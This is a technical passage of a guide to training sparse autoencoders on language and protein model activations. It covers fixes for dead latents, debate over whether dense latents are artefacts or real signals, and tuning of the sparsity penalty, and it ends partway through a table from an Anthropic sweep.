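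Marking every latent as dead has a similar effect, since it spreads the update over the whole dictionary. To check this, the team deliberately applied ghost gradients to all latents for the first K steps. Results improved steadily as K rose from 0 to 100,000 with the original loss, but K made little difference with the corrected loss. This pattern is consistent with the team's explanation, which the team calls a conjecture.

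Whether resampling or ghost gradients worked better depended on the site, so a test at only one site could have favored either method. Resampling did relatively better on MLP neuron activations and ghost gradients on MLP outputs, although the outputs are a linear transformation of the activations plus a constant. The team suspected that it hadn't tuned the hyperparameters well enough at each site.

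Ghost gradients can also cause training failures. Some of the team's runs diverged because a latent marked as dead occasionally fired with a high pre-activation, which the exponential turned into an enormous value (a pre-activation of 20 becomes about 485 million). Capping the exponential at 1 for positive pre-activations stopped the divergences. With a very small L1 penalty, training with ghost gradients could also fail where resampling converged, though the resulting L0 would have been too high to be useful.

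### AuxK

Gao and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea, called AuxK, in their TopK SAEs. Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error and let ê be an attempt to rebuild e from the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations. The loss is then

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux, with α usually 1/32

A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. k_aux is a power of two near half the activation dimension, typically 512. AuxK reuses the encoder's computation, so it adds only about 10% to training compute.

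Gao and colleagues report that AuxK and tied initialisation, in which each encoder vector starts parallel to its decoder vector, together eliminate almost all dead latents by the end of training. In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, this combination produced most of the reduction. Tied initialisation also substantially improved the MSE. A team that uses AuxK without tied initialisation shouldn't expect to match the 7% of dead latents that Gao and colleagues reported for their largest SAE.

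Gao and colleagues normalise the AuxK loss, L_aux, separately for each token because the size of the error changes during training. If the code divides by the squared length of e, an L_aux near 1 means that the dead latents explain almost none of the error. The total loss can jump by about 0.03 when the first latents reach the 10-million-token limit. This happens around training step 76 at a batch size of 131,072 and around step 2,440 at 4,096. The jump is harmless, but it is a reason to compare runs by MSE rather than total loss.

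The frequency histogram also changes, because a latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens keeps returning to the dead group and getting more training. Few latents should therefore stay far below a frequency of 10⁻⁷. Gao and colleagues found a single peak in their histograms, without the second peak of ultra-low-frequency latents that Bricken and colleagues saw.

### Where AuxK stalls

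AuxK is much less effective on some other models. On layer 24 of the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that it reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to a plateau of about 25%. On the worst models they tested, more than 75% of latents stayed dead.

AuxK passes the dead latents through a ReLU before using them, so a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to ê and gets no gradient, just as in the main loss. AuxK can therefore train a latent that repeatedly falls outside the top k, but it can't directly train one that is negative on every input. The plateau on ESM3 fits this account. ESM3's γ is about 8, for which the formula for the share of latents that start out negative on every input gives 30%.

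On artificial data with γ = 20, latents that had only been losing the competition recovered about as fast without AuxK as with it. AuxK's unexpected benefit was preventing new deaths during this recovery. With it, almost no latents fell below zero, because the auxiliary gradient helped keep them positive.

Latents that had been negative from the start did not recover any faster, because AuxK did not noticeably speed up the learning of the decoder bias.

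At γ = 30, AuxK no longer prevented the new deaths. The same turnover occurs on real activations. In a run on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents losing the competition fell by 79 percentage points during this phase, and the share of always-negative latents rose by 76.

One result doesn't fit this account well. On artificial data with γ = 40, nearly half of the latents should start out always negative, yet by around 800,000 steps AuxK had brought the dead count close to that of a mean-centred run. The untreated run had not recovered after 2 million steps. Simon and colleagues attribute AuxK's success to the gradient it gives latents that would otherwise be stuck, but by their own argument, always-negative latents get no gradient. There may be an indirect route to recovery that they haven't identified.

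The starting value of the decoder bias probably explains much of the difference between the good and bad results. Gao and colleagues start it at the geometric median of the data, which removes most of the constant shift before training begins. Their dead latents were therefore mostly the kind that AuxK can revive. If a run with AuxK levels off with many dead latents, the next check is the largest pre-activation of each dead latent over a sample of inputs. Where that maximum is below zero, a larger α or k_aux doesn't directly help, and mean-centring is the better remedy.

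### A penalty on inactive latents

In January 2025, Anthropic described a different approach for JumpReLU SAEs, which pushes latents upwards whenever they don't fire. With p_i for the pre-activation of latent i, θ_i for its threshold and v_i for its decoder vector, the extra loss is

L_P = λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − p_i) ‖v_i‖

The pre-act loss is zero for a latent above its threshold. For a latent below it, the gradient raises the pre-activation, p_i, and lowers the threshold. Anthropic's printed formula uses the latent's final value instead of p_i. That value is zero whenever the latent is inactive, so the encoder would get no gradient from this term. The name "pre-act loss" suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation, and code that follows the printed formula would give a much weaker treatment.

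The coefficient λ_P is only 3 × 10⁻⁶ because the penalty acts on nearly every input. If a latent fires on one input in 10,000, this penalty pushes it up on 9,999 inputs for every one on which the sparsity penalty pushes it down.

Unlike AuxK, this penalty gives a gradient to latents whose pre-activations are negative on every input. But it contains no information about what the SAE is failing to reconstruct. For a latent that never fires, the average gradient moves the encoder vector towards the mean activation. The latent can learn something useful only after it starts firing and the reconstruction loss begins to train it.

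The same recipe sets the encoder biases so that every latent fires from the start. One way is to run a sample of inputs through the encoder with zero biases, find the value each latent's pre-activation exceeds on the desired share of inputs, and choose the bias that moves this value to the threshold. Anthropic's target share is 10,000/m for a dictionary of m latents, so about 10,000 latents fire on each input at first. Each latent therefore fires on about 1% of inputs in a dictionary of a million latents, and on about 10% in a dictionary of 100,000. With 10,000 latents or fewer, every latent would fire on every input, so a small dictionary needs a lower target.

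Since each latent gets its own bias, this initialisation also cancels the constant shift from a large mean. Simon and colleagues note the connection to mean-centring. In a run that uses it, the dead count at step 0 should be zero and L0 should start near 10,000. Anthropic also raises λ over the entire run, so L0 can still be high at the halfway point of a healthy run.

Anthropic calls the penalty "extremely helpful" for reducing dead latents and thinks the bias initialisation is important. However, it published no counts of dead latents for either and had not extensively tested the individual choices, so the evidence for both is weaker than the evidence for AuxK.

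### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) prevents latents from dying by restricting the encoder, without an extra loss term. It defines a latent's alignment score as the dot product of its encoder vector w and decoder vector v, which should be near 1 for a working latent. In ordinary SAEs, the scores cluster near 1 and near 0.

Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every latent. The optimiser trains a free vector a, and the SAE computes the encoder vector from it:

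w = a + ((1 − a · v) / ‖v‖²) v

Taking the dot product of both sides with v gives w · v = a · v + 1 − a · v = 1. The encoder can still learn any component perpendicular to v, which it needs to tell similar features apart.

In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, about 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, but almost none were dead with aligned training, which also improved reconstruction. Aligned training also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and in runs ten times as long (500 million tokens).

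The reason the constraint prevents deaths is less certain. It may slow the usual way of dying, in which an unsuccessful latent's weights shrink towards zero, because the part of w along v can't shrink unless v grows. This is more likely than Brzozowski and Chung's explanation that the constraint keeps latents from becoming inactive in the first place, since the constraint doesn't guarantee that a latent will fire. For example, a latent with w = v = (1, 0) and an encoder bias of −10 has a perfect score but doesn't fire on any input whose first entry is below 10.

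The constraint also doesn't remove the shift caused by a large mean, since w · μ can still be strongly negative. Both test models were language models, where that shift is usually small, so the method still needs to be tested on a model such as ESM3 or AlphaFold3.

In an ordinary SAE, a dot product far from 1 helps identify latents that fire without being useful. Aligned training also removes this diagnostic, because it makes every latent's dot product 1.

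### What a response shows about the cause

The treatments differ in which latents they can reach and in where they send them.

| Treatment | Latents it acts on | What it moves them towards |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | all those marked dead | badly reconstructed inputs |
| Ghost gradients | all those marked dead | the reconstruction error |
| AuxK | those marked dead, on inputs where their pre-activation is positive | the reconstruction error |
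| Inactive-latent penalty | any latent, on inputs where it is silent | firing more often |
| Encoder-bias initialisation | every latent, once | a chosen firing frequency |
| Aligned training | every latent, throughout | agreement between encoder and decoder |

AuxK is the most informative of these treatments because it is the most selective. If it revives nearly all the dead latents, most of them were probably losing the competition for the top k, rather than having pre-activations stuck below zero. If many stay dead, a large mean is the first cause to suspect. The inactive-latent penalty should work in both cases, so you learn little about the cause when it succeeds.

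How latents behave after resampling helps explain why they died. Latents that survive once they have good new weights probably had a bad start. If resampled latents die again at the same rate, the likely causes are a sparsity penalty that is too strong, a learning rate that is too high or, in a TopK run, a k that is too small.

Another test is to switch the treatment off partway through training. If the dead count stays low, the latents no longer depend on the treatment. If it climbs back, the conditions that killed them are still there. Training has to continue after the switch for longer than the window used to count dead latents, or the count can't rise. Google DeepMind found that switching off ghost gradients partway through had little effect on the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered.

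A treatment that makes no difference is harder to interpret. By April 2024, resampling no longer lowered Anthropic's loss, but there were hardly any dead latents left to resample. We can learn something about the cause from a treatment only if the untreated run has many dead latents and the two runs are otherwise identical.

### Whether revived latents are useful

Treatments that reduce dead latents sometimes improve the dictionary too. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 biological concepts with mean-centring and 61 without it. On artificial data with γ = 40, Simon and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest dictionary vector was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

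Other changes reduce the dead count but make the SAE worse. Brzozowski and Chung tested weight tying, which keeps the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder throughout training. It left fewer dead latents than standard training but harmed reconstruction. Rescaling the activations on ESM3 also left fewer dead latents, but the SAE captured fewer concepts. The ReLU SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison had about as many dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer, but reconstructed less well at the same L0.

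Live latents can still be useful when most of an SAE's latents are dead. Google DeepMind used a GPT-2 XL SAE in which most of the 131,072 latents were dead. One of the live latents represented anger, and adding its decoder vector to the model's activations produced angry text more effectively than an earlier method and damaged the model's predictions less.

The dead count is especially weak evidence when the treatment targets it directly. Gao and colleagues apply AuxK to latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, and they use the same threshold to count dead latents. A latent that fires once in that window counts as live, even if it contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

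A direct check is to remove the revived latents from a trained SAE and measure how much the error grows. If a latent has value f and a unit-length decoder vector v, removing it changes the squared error on an input from ‖r‖² to

‖r + fv‖² = ‖r‖² + 2f(r · v) + f²

In a well-trained SAE, the middle term averages roughly zero, because otherwise a small change to the decoder would lower the error. Removing the latent then raises the MSE by about the average of f² over all inputs, which Gao and colleagues use as a measure of a latent's importance. Suppose a treatment revives 10,000 latents, each of which fires on one input in a million with a value of 2. Together they lower the MSE by about 10,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 = 0.04. If the MSE is 40, the improvement is 0.1%.

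This measure undervalues latents for rare features, which can be useful even though they barely affect the average error. The strongest examples for a random sample of the revived latents are therefore worth reading too. If those examples have no recognisable subject and the latents' total importance is tiny, the treatment has only turned dead latents into ultra-low-frequency ones.

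## Latents that fire too often: artefact or real signal

When a latent fires on 30% of tokens, its strongest examples often have no recognisable subject. Researchers disagree about whether such latents are a training fault or represent signals that the model uses almost all the time. Removing them makes sense if they are a fault, but it makes the SAE a worse description of the model if the signals are real.

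### Thresholds and typical counts

The 10% threshold for calling a latent dense is a convention, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) also gives counts at 5%, 20% and 30%.

Dense latents make up a tiny part of most dictionaries. In the SAEs with 131,072 latents that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 9B in 2024, fewer than 80 latents passed the 10% threshold, even at the highest L0, and almost none did in the sparsest SAEs. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more dense latents than Gated SAEs, which use separate computations to decide whether a latent fires and how strongly.

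The count also depends on the layer. Sun and colleagues studied SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B and found that the share of dense latents was steady from layer 5 to layer 23, then rose in the last two layers. Their percentages for the final layer, 25, imply a little over 100 dense latents, or about 0.6% of the dictionary. A count that high is normal in the final layer but would be unusual in the middle of the model.

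Even a few dense latents can account for much of the SAE's activity, because L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, the average latent fires on 0.4% of tokens. If 50 latents (0.3% of the total) each fire on 20% of tokens, they contribute 10 to the L0, or 16% of all firings. It's therefore worth logging the dense latents' share of L0 alongside their number.

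In the extreme case, the whole SAE becomes dense. As k approaches the dimension of the activations, d, an SAE can reconstruct them well by learning the k directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every input. To detect this, Gao and colleagues averaged the firing frequencies of the d densest latents. On GPT-2 small, where d = 768, dense solutions began to appear at k = 256 and were obvious at k = 512. At k = 512, the MSE also became much less sensitive to dictionary size, and the latents were noticeably less interpretable. Such an SAE has clearly failed, usually because L0 was set too high, a problem that also occurs in runs that look healthy. The dispute is about the few dozen dense latents in an otherwise sparse SAE.

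### Reasons to suspect an artefact

Gao and colleagues examined many SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The ten densest latents often included two whose decoder vectors pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The less dense of the two always seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs were an optimisation failure, in which one latent fires when it shouldn't and the other cancels its effect.

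One of these latents marks the first token of a text. Its value there is about 14.7, but it also fires weakly on many later tokens for no apparent reason. It is active on about 30% of tokens, although only one token in 64 is a first token in these runs. About 95% of its firings are therefore on other tokens, and Gao and colleagues suspect that these are interference. If you counted only the large values, its frequency would be under 2%, too low for the latent to count as dense.

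A different sign of trouble came from an experiment with the sparsity penalty. Anthropic wanted to stop L1 from shrinking latent values, so in early 2024 the team tried replacing it with

penalty for a latent with value f = (A/B) tanh(Bf)

The slope of this penalty is A(1 − tanh²(Bf)). With B = 1, the slope is 0.99A at f = 0.1 and only 0.01A at f = 3. The penalty therefore pushes a weakly active latent towards zero about as hard as L1 does, but has almost no effect on a strongly active one.

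The usual metrics improved, often by a wide margin. At a given L0, the SAEs recovered more of the language model's loss. But their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a large increase in high-frequency latents, the densest of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Varying A and B over a wide range didn't help, and neither did several small changes to the architecture.

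Anthropic had no firm explanation. If dense latents appeared simply because tanh pushes latents down less than L1 does, a strong enough tanh penalty should have removed them, but it didn't. The result shows that the number of dense latents depends on the training objective as well as on the activations, but not which penalty gives the more accurate picture. L1 penalizes a dense latent on every token where it fires, so it might be suppressing real dense signals that tanh lets through.

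The clearest artefact comes from a large mean activation, which adds a constant shift that silences some latents and makes others fire on every input. At initialisation the two effects are symmetrical, and with an outlier severity (γ) of 8, about 30% of the latents in a ReLU SAE are always on. In a TopK SAE, at most k latents can be always on. These latents carry no information about the content of the input, and centring the activations should remove them.

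### Retraining without the dense subspace

If dense latents are a by-product of training, an SAE should produce them whatever directions are available to it. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

1. Train a TopK SAE on 1 billion tokens and find its dense latents.
2. Remove from every activation the part that lies in the subspace spanned by those latents. If the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis of the subspace, x becomes x − QQᵀx.
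3. Train a new SAE on what is left.
4. As a control, repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The SAE trained on activations with the dense subspace removed learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. So the dense latents come from particular directions in the activations, and training doesn't replace them when those directions are removed.

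This is the best evidence against the view that dense latents are training noise, but it has two gaps. The control matched the number of latents removed but not the variance removed. Dense latents probably account for much more variance than the same number of sparse ones, so a fairer control would remove directions with similar variance. The experiment also can't distinguish a meaningful signal from a constant offset. If a dense latent only reproduced part of the mean, removing its direction would remove that part of the mean too, and the latent wouldn't reappear.

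Sun and colleagues also tracked the number of dense latents during training. The count levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training doesn't get rid of them. This is weaker evidence, because an SAE stuck in a poor local minimum would also have a stable count.

### Opposed pairs

The opposed latents that Gao and colleagues saw turn out to be very common. Sun and colleagues measure them with an antipodality score. For latent i, with encoder vector w_i and decoder vector v_i, the score is

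s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(w_i, w_j) × cos(v_i, v_j)

For example, if latent i has a partner with cosine similarities of −0.95 for the encoder and −0.98 for the decoder, its score is at least 0.93. Two near-identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found that scores near 1 came only from opposed pairs. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

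An SAE may learn such pairs because latent values can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions around a typical value needs one latent for each side. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives when this should happen. With a weak sparsity penalty, a variable active less than half of the time gets one latent, and a variable active more often gets a pair. The paper's simulations match this prediction.

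A small example with an L1 penalty shows where the one-half comes from. Suppose the SAE must reproduce a variable exactly, using a fixed offset from the decoder bias plus whatever the latents add.

- If the variable takes the values 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4 on five inputs, the best offset is 0. One latent supplies the 2 and the 4, for a total penalty of 6.
- If the values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an offset of 0 would need a latent that fires on four of the five inputs, with a total penalty of 10. An offset of 2 needs one latent for the values above 2 and another for those below, but the total penalty is only 6.

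The penalty is smallest when the offset is the median of the variable. If the variable is zero more than half the time, the median is zero and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are values on both sides of the median, and neither latent in the pair has to fire on more than half the inputs. This fits the firing frequencies of 10% to 50% that researchers typically report for dense latents.

If one latent in an opposed pair cancels the other's mistakes, the two must fire on the same tokens, whereas latents that cover two sides of one axis should never fire together. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that the latents in most pairs never fire together. This is strong evidence against cancellation as the general explanation, though cancellation may still explain some of the pairs in GPT-2.

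The pairing is an artefact of an activation rule that forbids negative values, even if the axis is real. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* notes that the pairs disappear with AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, positive or negative.

Opposed pairs are also specific to SAEs. Anthropic looked for them among the dense latents of a cross-layer transcoder and found none. This related network predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its input. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. A lack of pairs in a transcoder is therefore no reason for concern.

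### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds, each with an automated test. The unembedding in the table is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token.

| Kind | What it tracks | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 in size | sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout |
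| Context-binding | the current topic, which differs between texts | over 75% of steering changes go the expected way | middle layers |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | over 20% of the encoder vector in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding | last layers |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most boosted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter | last layer |
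| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 for predicting when the latent fires | early layers |
| Principal component | the direction of greatest variance | cosine similarity above 0.75 | one pair in most layers |

The AUC in the table is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a token where the latent fires than to one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

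It makes sense for some of these signals to be dense. Predicting a full stop, for example, depends on how far into the sentence the model is, and that information is relevant at every token. Gao and colleagues had already found position latents in GPT-2 small. Regardless of how they trained the SAE, the densest latent (active on about 40% of tokens) grew stronger later in the text, and the next densest (about 35%) grew stronger earlier in the text. An optimisation accident would be unlikely to produce the same two latents every time.

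Nullspace latents show why examples alone are not enough to judge a dense latent. They are hard to interpret from the tokens on which they fire, yet some have a measurable effect on the model's predictions. Removing one pair from the model's activations lowered the entropy of its predictions, so the model became more confident. The effect shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues froze the scale factor of the final normalisation step, which suggests that the model controls its confidence by writing to a direction that doesn't favour any token. A larger component in that direction makes the normalisation shrink everything else, which flattens the predictions. Some nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, however, and their function is unknown. At layer 25, nullspace latents make up about 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents another 20%.

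The evidence for context-binding latents is less convincing. In one text, a pair of latents at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and used a second language model to judge which topic the continuation resembled. Its verdict was uncertain in 2–5% of cases when the comparison examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. This is consistent with the latents marking whichever topic is current, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they could instead represent a general property that nobody has identified.

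Some dense latents may exist just to reconstruct high-variance directions. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another 2025 workshop paper, reported that dense latents align with such directions. The fuller study by Sun and colleagues found that only a small group does. One pair usually covers most of the first principal component, and most other dense latents are largely unrelated to the top five components. Changing L0 or the dictionary size neither removed the pair nor added many more.

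Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They chose the cutoffs in their tests for illustration. Most of their interpretation comes from JumpReLU SAEs on one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer. Anthropic did somewhat better on its transcoder, finding plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest latents out of 30 million. Most of the six concerned tokenisation or grammar.

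### A real subspace with arbitrary latents

A dense latent can lie in a meaningful subspace without being meaningful on its own. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different seeds learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it.

A sparsity penalty helps an SAE pick out individual directions only when the features are sparse. Suppose two features each occur on 1% of tokens, independently. Two latents aligned with them add 0.02 to L0. If the SAE instead uses latents rotated by 45 degrees, each feature needs two latents, and the contribution to L0 doubles to 0.04. The penalty therefore favours the aligned latents. But if both signals are present on every token, the SAE needs two active latents per token with either choice, so L0 is the same and the penalty doesn't favour the aligned ones. Some uninterpretable dense latents may therefore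 be mixtures of two or three interpretable signals.

Latents that aren't dense can also lie in subspaces that reappear across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared seeds across several models, layers and types of SAE. The latents that failed to reappear were mostly low-frequency, and they too were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. A reproducible subspace is good evidence that the latents reflect something in the activations, but it doesn't show that a dense signal is the cause.

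### Penalising frequency directly

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way to remove dense latents from JumpReLU SAEs. They point out that the usual L0 penalty depends only on the average firing frequency. If p_i is the frequency of latent i, the penalty is λ Σ p_i, so one latent that fires on 50% of tokens costs exactly as much as fifty latents that fire on 1% each. Their alternative adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

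penalty = λ Σ p_i (1 + p_i / p₀)

The constant p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes as large as the original one. Using only the squared term would be simpler, but it would pull rare latents towards the average frequency. The combined penalty leaves the left side of the histogram mostly unchanged.

In SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated the dense latents. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

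To test whether the latents had become more interpretable, the team had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict the latent's values. The average score over all latents showed no clear pattern, but dense latents barely affect a plain average because there are so few of them. If 990 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and ten each fire on 40% and score 0.1, the plain average is 0.89, while the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.26. The weighted average better reflects the latents you would find active on a random token. On this measure, the new SAEs tended to beat standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0.

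These results don't settle whether the penalty removed a fault or hid a real signal. With p₀ = 0.1, a single latent that fires on 50% of tokens incurs a penalty of 3.0λ. If five latents split those tokens evenly, each firing on 10% of all tokens, the total penalty is only 1.0λ. An SAE can therefore lower its penalty by splitting a dense latent into several less frequent ones, even if none of them is easier to interpret. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility. They also hadn't tested the SAEs on practical tasks such as steering, and weren't sure that removing dense latents was the right goal.

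A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a separate post of the same work, made the objection more forcefully, arguing that dense latents might be the basis directions of a subspace the model uses all the time. Splitting them would then take the SAE further from the model's features, even while interpretability scores improved. The team replied that something like this was quite plausible and that they offered the penalty as an idea to build on, not as a better method.

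Later results from Sun and colleagues strengthen the objection, at least for position and nullspace latents. Using a frequency penalty by default therefore seems unwise. The penalty is easier to justify when dense latents interfere with a particular use and slightly worse reconstruction is acceptable.

### Tests for a given run

Most of the useful tests need only a trained SAE and a sample of activations.

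The first check on a dense latent is whether it only reproduces the mean activation. This requires measuring the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the mean activation, and how much the latent's value varies. A latent that points along the mean, fires on nearly every token and always has about the same value is reproducing a constant. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents closely aligned with the decoder bias, which often approximates the mean. Alignment alone doesn't make a latent an artefact, because it can still carry information if its value changes from token to token. If doubt remains, a short training run on centred activations can show whether the latent returns.

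Whether a latent tracks position is also easy to check. Sun and colleagues took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured each token's distance from the start of the text, the last full stop or the last newline. They then computed the rank correlation between that distance and the projection of the token's activation onto the latent's decoder vector. The projection works better than the latent's value, which is zero on one whole side of the axis. A rank correlation can miss a latent that responds only to the first token, so it helps to also plot the average value at each position.

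The check for opposed pairs is to compute the antipodality score and then count how often the two latents fire together. If one fires on 40% of tokens and the other on 35%, they would fire together on 14% by chance. A joint firing rate near zero means they cover two sides of one axis, which is normal. A rate well above 14% suggests that one is cancelling the other.

If a second seed is available, principal angles can show how similar the two dense subspaces are. The angles range from 0 degrees for shared directions to 90 degrees for directions with nothing in common. Small angles between seeds suggest that the dense latents come from the activations, especially if an equal number of ordinary latents gives much larger angles. The same comparison works across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the dense subspace was similar across layers 0–4 and across layers 10–22, but changed sharply near the end of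 the model. A middle layer whose dense subspace differs from those of both neighbours may have had a bad run.

Retraining with the dense subspace removed is the test that takes the most compute, but a partial run is enough because the number of dense latents settles early. Centring the activations first prevents a constant offset from being mistaken for a signal, and the control run should remove other directions with about as much variance as the dense ones. Delisle and Tan use a milder version in which the first principal component bypasses the SAE, so the dictionary doesn't have to represent it. They compare the result with bypassing a random direction.

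If the retrained SAE has few dense latents and the control has many, the original dense latents reflect the activations and are usually worth keeping. If new dense latents appear in similar numbers, the training settings are producing them, and the first thing to try is a lower L0.

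## Tuning the sparsity penalty

In a ReLU or JumpReLU run, the usual way to lower L0 is to raise the sparsity coefficient, λ. But λ only sets how strongly active latents are penalized, and the resulting L0 also depends on the layer, the dictionary size and the implementation. Researchers therefore train a sweep, a set of SAEs that differ only in λ, and choose among the results. A sweep also helps diagnose failures, because healthy runs at different λ follow predictable patterns and a failed run usually breaks one of them.

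### What λ does to a single latent

Take a latent with value f and a unit-length decoder vector v, and let r be the reconstruction error x − x̂. If the code sums the squared error over the entries of the activation and adds an L1 penalty, then on any input where the latent fires,

gradient for f = λ − 2 (r · v)

Training raises f when r · v is above λ/2 and lowers it when r · v is below λ/2. If a latent fires by accident, r · v is close to zero and the gradient is about λ. Training then changes the encoder until the latent stops firing on such inputs, which is how the penalty makes the SAE sparse.

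The same gradient makes useful latents too small. Suppose an input contains a feature of strength g along v, and no other latent represents it. Then r · v = g − f, and the gradient reaches zero at

f = g − λ/2

The sparsity penalty lowers feature activations, an effect called shrinkage. With λ = 1, the SAE reconstructs a feature of strength 4 at 3.5 and a feature of strength 0.4 at 0.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives this result for code that averages the squared error over the d entries, where the shortfall is dλ/2. Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, with λ = 0.002. The formula therefore predicts that each value will be about 0.51 too low.

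Real latents overlap, so it is better to measure shrinkage than to calculate it from λ. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use

reconstruction bias = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of (x̂ · x)

A reconstruction bias of 1 means rescaling the reconstructions wouldn't improve them, and a bias below 1 means they are too small. For L1 SAEs on the layer 20 attention outputs of Gemma-7B, the bias was 0.90 at the weakest penalty and 0.72 at the strongest.

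Correcting the shrunken activations after training recovers only a little of the lost quality. In one experiment, freezing the directions of a trained L1 SAE and learning a new scale and offset for each latent removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a Gated SAE, so the L1 penalty probably also leads to worse directions.

An L0 penalty doesn't cause shrinkage, because it adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever the latent's value. Representing a feature of strength g lowers the squared error by g², so firing lowers the total loss when g is above √λ. At λ = 0.16, the cutoff is 0.4 with an L0 penalty and 0.08 with L1, so you can't reuse a λ chosen for one penalty with the other.

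The L0 penalty also works only if the activation function has a trainable threshold. In the comments on the forum post *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers explains that switching their JumpReLU SAE to a plain ReLU would in effect train it with no sparsity penalty. The gradient estimate for the L0 term trains only the thresholds, and a plain ReLU has no threshold to train, so changing λ in such a run would not affect L0.

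### How an SAE can evade the penalty

Unless the code controls the length of the decoder vectors, training can lower an L1 penalty towards zero without turning off any latents. Dividing a latent's value f by s > 1 and multiplying its decoder vector by s leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the latent's penalty from λf to λf/s.

When smaller activations and longer decoder vectors reduce the L1 term without making the latents sparser, L0 stays high in the logs, and a larger λ hardly changes it. A steadily growing average decoder vector length confirms this diagnosis.

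McDougall and colleagues still use the older fix of rescaling every decoder vector to unit length after each step, and they also remove the part of the gradient that points along the vector before the Adam update. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe lets the length vary but includes it in the penalty:

penalty = λ Σ f_i ‖v_i‖

Rescaling no longer helps, since (f/s)(s‖v‖) = f‖v‖. With this version, f alone has no fixed scale, so plots and thresholds should use f‖v‖.

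TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but a latent with a large value could enter the top k even if its decoder vector is short. In *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) therefore rank latents by f‖v‖, the latent's value times the length of its decoder vector. Their version with decoder vectors fixed at unit length explained at least 5 percentage points less of the variance, but they suspect it had a bug, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

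### Anthropic's April 2024 sweep

Anthropic published a clear example of how λ affects a run. All nine SAEs in the table have 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps. The last column, calculated from the others, is the average value of an active latent.

| Activations | λ | L0 | L1 | Normalised MSE | Loss recovered | L1 / L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% | 0.17 |
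| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% | 0.30 |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% | 0.35 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% | 0.36 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% | 0.81 |
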